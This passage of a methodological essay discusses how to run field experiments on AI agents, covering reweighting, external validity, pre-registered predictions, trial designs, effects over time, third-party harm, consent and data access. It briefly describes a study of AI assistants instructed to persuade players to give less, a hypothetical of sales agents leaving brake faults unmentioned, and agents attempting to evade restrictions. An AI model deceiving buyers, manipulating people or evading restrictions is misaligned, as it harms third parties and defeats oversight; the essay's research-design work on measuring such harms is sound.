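Pearl and Bareinboim also cover the case where the treatment itself changes *z*. The right weights are then each group's share among people who have received the treatment, so the company would have to ask buyers what they believe at the moment the agent requests the tip. It should ask only a random sample of them, because the question might affect what they give.

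The groups also no longer contain the same kinds of people, and better weights do not solve this problem. In the game, the experimenters decided at random who learned that nobody would be paid. On the marketplace, the buyers who come to believe this may be the ones who least want to tip. They might tip less than 9.36% of the time, while buyers who still think about the seller might tip more than 24.31% of the time.

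Even if these errors cancel out in the overall rate, they could still make the forecast for the line about the seller wrong. If the belief is mainly an excuse, buyers who lose it may find another excuse, and tips will rise by less than the formula predicts.

Reweighting has had modest success even in easier conditions. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies that tested 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, where laboratories had followed shared instructions as closely as they could. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political views. The actual results fell outside the prediction intervals too often, so the sites must have differed in other ways. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such traits explained less than 10% of the differences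 between sites.

Jin and colleagues put the measured and unexplained differences on a common scale and found that the unexplained ones were often no larger. Researchers can use this to decide how wide a prediction interval should be. However, Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, and those studies differ much less than a game and a marketplace do.

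### Too many differences and too few settings

Stakes and the freedom to leave are features of the setting, so reweighting the people in it cannot adjust for them. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with microcredit. It uses trials in six countries to try to predict how loans affect household revenue in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for features of the lending environment, such as interest rates and loan sizes. The data therefore cannot determine at least four combinations of those terms, however many borrowers each trial includes.

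A researcher who compares only one game with one deployment cannot separate the effects of the differences between them. In an invented example, an AI label lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points in a game where stakes are low and players cannot leave, and by 34 points in sales calls where stakes are high and people can hang up. The higher stakes and the freedom to leave together add 24 points to the drop, but the researcher cannot tell how much each contributes. A landlord whose tenants have a lot at stake and must deal with an AI agent therefore cannot use these results to predict how much the label will lower cooperation.

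Boyarsky and colleagues would report a range and state the assumptions behind it. If neither feature can change the effect by more than 20 points, each must add at least 4, and the landlord should expect a drop of 14 to 30 points. A stricter limit gives a narrower range. With a limit below 12 points, the two features' effects cannot add up to 24, so that limit must be wrong. They recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and showing how each one changes the range.

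This simple version also assumes that the two effects can be added together, which would be wrong if high stakes mattered only to people who could leave. An experimenter could reduce the uncertainty more convincingly by running the game again with players free to walk away.

### Writing down the prediction

A useful prediction includes the size of the effect, its uncertainty, and what result would count against the mechanism. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Active Site shows why it helps to record predictions in advance (METR, 2026). They tested whether AI helped 153 novices carry out laboratory biology over eight weeks. AI had no significant effect on whether the novices completed the three core tasks, which surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. Without a record of those predictions, many people could have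 said afterwards that they had expected this result.

The prediction also determines how large the test must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in tipping from 15.3% to 24.3% at the usual 5% significance level, the marketplace would need about 300 buyers who see the line about the seller and 300 who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would require about 520 buyers per group. Detecting a rise of only 3 points would take about 2,400 per group even at the 5% level, so a small test that finds no effect would not rule out the mechanism.

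### Choosing a design

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to an AI or a person | The average effect of replacing the person | Which feature of the AI caused the effect | A lender had AI or human callers phone borrowers chosen at random |
| Cut-off rule | The effect on cases near the cut-off | The effect on other cases, and whether anything else changes at the cut-off | AI callers kept debts of 300 yuan or less |
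| Paired comparisons in logs | Whether behaviour differs between similar encounters | What people believed, and whether the encounters really were alike | Drivers cut in closer in front of Waymos than in front of other cars |
| Parallel markets | The effect of changing the agent while people and goods stay the same | How people would behave if they traded for themselves | Project Deal ran the same market four times |
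| Staged roll-out | The effect on whole places, including people who never use the agent | Whether something else happened at the same time | German petrol stations adopted pricing software on different dates, though nobody assigned the dates |

Random assignment gives the most trustworthy answer, but it often tests several changes together. When the lender replaced human callers with AI, it changed the voice, the conversation and the timing of later calls. To test one mechanism, researchers have to randomise that mechanism alone. For the tip request, this means randomly showing or omitting the line about the seller, with the same AI agent in both groups.

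Cut-off rules and log comparisons take less work because the company has already done what the researchers want to study. A cut-off is better than a log comparison if people cannot choose which side they fall on. Log comparisons help researchers find differences worth testing, but they seldom show why a difference exists.

Parallel markets suit agents better than people because an agent can start each run with no memory of the others, whereas people who haggled over the same bicycle four times would remember the earlier prices. In a staged roll-out, the company introduces the agent in some places before others. The places still waiting provide a fair comparison if the company chooses the order at random, but not if it starts where customers seem most eager.

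### Effects that take time

Most games end within an hour, but an effect can fade or grow even in that time. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played five rounds of a collective-risk game in groups of up to five. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to put towards preventing a fictional flood. If a group contributed less than an average of 6 tokens per player, there was an 80% chance that everyone in it would lose the tokens they had kept.

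In some groups, players made a provisional choice and then chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds before making a final one. The researchers had instructed the assistant to encourage either higher or lower contributions. Some versions also adapted their arguments to how much the player had seemed to care about other people's earnings in an earlier test.

| Groups | Targets met in five rounds | Average contribution | Average bonus |
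|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message for giving more | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI for giving more, not adapted | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI for giving more, adapted | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI for giving less, not adapted | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| AI for giving less, adapted | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The helpful assistant's effect faded after the first round, even though players kept chatting with it before every decision. The harmful assistant's effect lasted throughout the game. A one-round experiment would not have shown this difference.

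Møller and colleagues warn that AI may be able to entrench selfish behaviour more easily than cooperation, but their comparison was somewhat uneven. The harmful assistant typically suggested giving two or three fewer tokens, whereas the helpful one suggested giving one more. Groups with no message already met the target in three-quarters of rounds, which left more room for harm than for improvement. Players who have just seen their group fail may also give less without further persuasion.

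Five rounds is still very short compared with the year of loan payments in the debt study, where the effect of a few days of AI calls never fully disappeared. Researchers running a deployment study should decide in advance how long to follow people and measure the outcome at several points.

### Adaptation, scale and new models

Companies and users also change their behaviour in response to what they learn. Waymo has made its cars more assertive, so older recordings may no longer show how drivers treat them. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. Once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers start selling products that lower it, and the population then differs from the one in the original trial.

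If naming the seller raises tips, other marketplaces will copy the idea, and buyers may stop noticing the line or believing it. The company could detect this by permanently leaving the line out for a small random group of buyers and tracking the difference in tips between them and everyone else.

Effects can also change when everyone uses an agent. In Project Deal, a better model got its owner a better price, but the advantages nearly cancelled out when both sides had one. In German postcodes with two petrol stations, margins rose only when both had adopted pricing software. A trial that assigns individual traders at random can miss such effects, because people with the new agent trade with people who don't have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation according to how participants affect one another. For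 the marketplace, this could mean randomising whole towns.

Assigning whole towns to each condition, rather than individual buyers, makes a trial much less precise. Suppose the company includes 200 buyers in each of 50 towns, and the behaviour of buyers in the same town has a correlation of 0.05. Those 10,000 buyers provide only about as much information as 900 unrelated ones.

The agent may also change before the study ends. Four new frontier models came out while METR's trial was running. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. These researchers worried about the model being updated mid-study and about participants becoming more skilled at using AI. One proposed solution is to use a fixed version of the model throughout.

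Testing a fixed version of the agent allows a clean comparison, but the company may have retired that version by the time the results appear. If the company wants to know how the agent performs as customers will meet it, researchers can allow updates, record their dates and randomly keep some customers on the old version for a while. Adding a new model to an existing trial may cost little, since METR found that most of the expense was fixed once it had recruited participants.

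### Counting the people outside the deal

If researchers measure only the principal's earnings, they may count it as a success when an agent takes money from somebody else. Before the study starts, they should list everyone who might gain or lose, including third parties. They should then measure each group's gains and losses separately. They cannot rely on complaints, because people may not know that an agent has harmed them. Services Australia did not know about the Medicare breach for 12 weeks.

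Suppose AI agents sell 1,000 used cars and owners sell another 1,000 themselves, with the cars assigned at random. The agents get £100 more per car, but they also leave 10 more brake faults unmentioned in total, and each of these costs other road users £4,000 on average. (These figures are invented.) Per sale, owners gain £100, buyers lose £100 and other road users lose £40. Researchers should report all three figures, because the net loss of £40 does not show who gained and who lost. They would also need a mechanic to check a random sample of cars from both groups, since neither the agents nor the owners can be trusted to report the faults they left out.

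Serious harm is usually rare, so even a fairly large trial may record none. If 1,000 sales lead to no accidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. On a marketplace with a million sales a year, that rate would mean about 3,000 accidents a year. Researchers can partly address this problem by counting more common warning signs, such as unmentioned faults or an agent's attempts to evade a restriction.

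### Consent from people who never agreed to take part

Players in a laboratory game have agreed to take part, but people in a field experiment often do not know they are in one. Political scientists generally run field experiments without asking for consent, according to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*. For instance, they may send people information about an election and then check whether those people voted. Asking for consent first could also spoil a study of how buyers treat an AI agent in ordinary life.

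Researchers can sometimes explain the study and ask for consent afterwards. In *Beyond the façade of generosity*, a field experiment with 307 passers-by, the researchers did this with those who had spoken to their confederate. They had also run a pilot to check whether the scene would distress people. People who refuse consent afterwards can withdraw their data but cannot undo the encounter, so this approach works only for harmless treatments. If a buyer has overpaid by £100, the researchers should at least refund the money.

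Third parties have less protection. US federal rules mention only the duty to reduce risks to research subjects, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*. Some people therefore question whether ethics boards should consider risks to anyone else, while others argue that researchers should address any such risks they can identify and prevent. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* discusses studies that deliberately infect volunteers, who might then infect others. US standards set no specific limits on the risks to bystanders in such studies and do not require their consent, although they seem to deserve as much protection as the volunteers.

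*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes several ways to deal with this risk, and they suit AI agents fairly well. Researchers can ask the people at risk for consent, isolate participants until the risk is close to zero, or monitor the surrounding community for infections. Researchers testing an AI agent could ask the maintainer of a software project for permission, but they could not ask every cyclist in a town. They could isolate the agent by giving it stored copies of websites, as OpenAI decided to do after the Medicare breach, but they would learn little about how outsiders respond.

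A field experiment has to rely mostly on limits and monitoring. The researchers can restrict what the agent may do, watch it while it works, and decide beforehand how much harm would make them stop. They should also be ready to inform and compensate the people affected.

Employees need protection too. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* points out that office staff could lose their jobs because of what they say to a researcher posing as a customer, even if the study is formally about their employer. British market research guidelines say staff must not suffer because of such exercises. A researcher who sends AI agents to haggle with shop staff should therefore keep the employees' names out of anything that reaches the shop.

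### Getting the data

Most of these measurements require records that only the company holds. Choi and colleagues could follow borrowers for a year because they had the lender's records. Waymo publishes its motion data, but the data don't include what other drivers believed. Outside researchers studying a closed model also depend on the company for logs, prompts and version details.

Companies may not want to share unfavourable results. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. If companies mainly publish trials in which their agents did well, the published record will make customers look more cooperative than they are.

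Researchers should agree on terms with the company before anyone knows the result. The agreement should list the records they will receive and guarantee their right to publish whatever they find. Customers' conversations are usually too private to release, but an independent auditor could rerun the analysis on the company's computers. The company may have no record of harm to third parties, so researchers will often need other sources as well, such as accident reports or a public agency's security logs.
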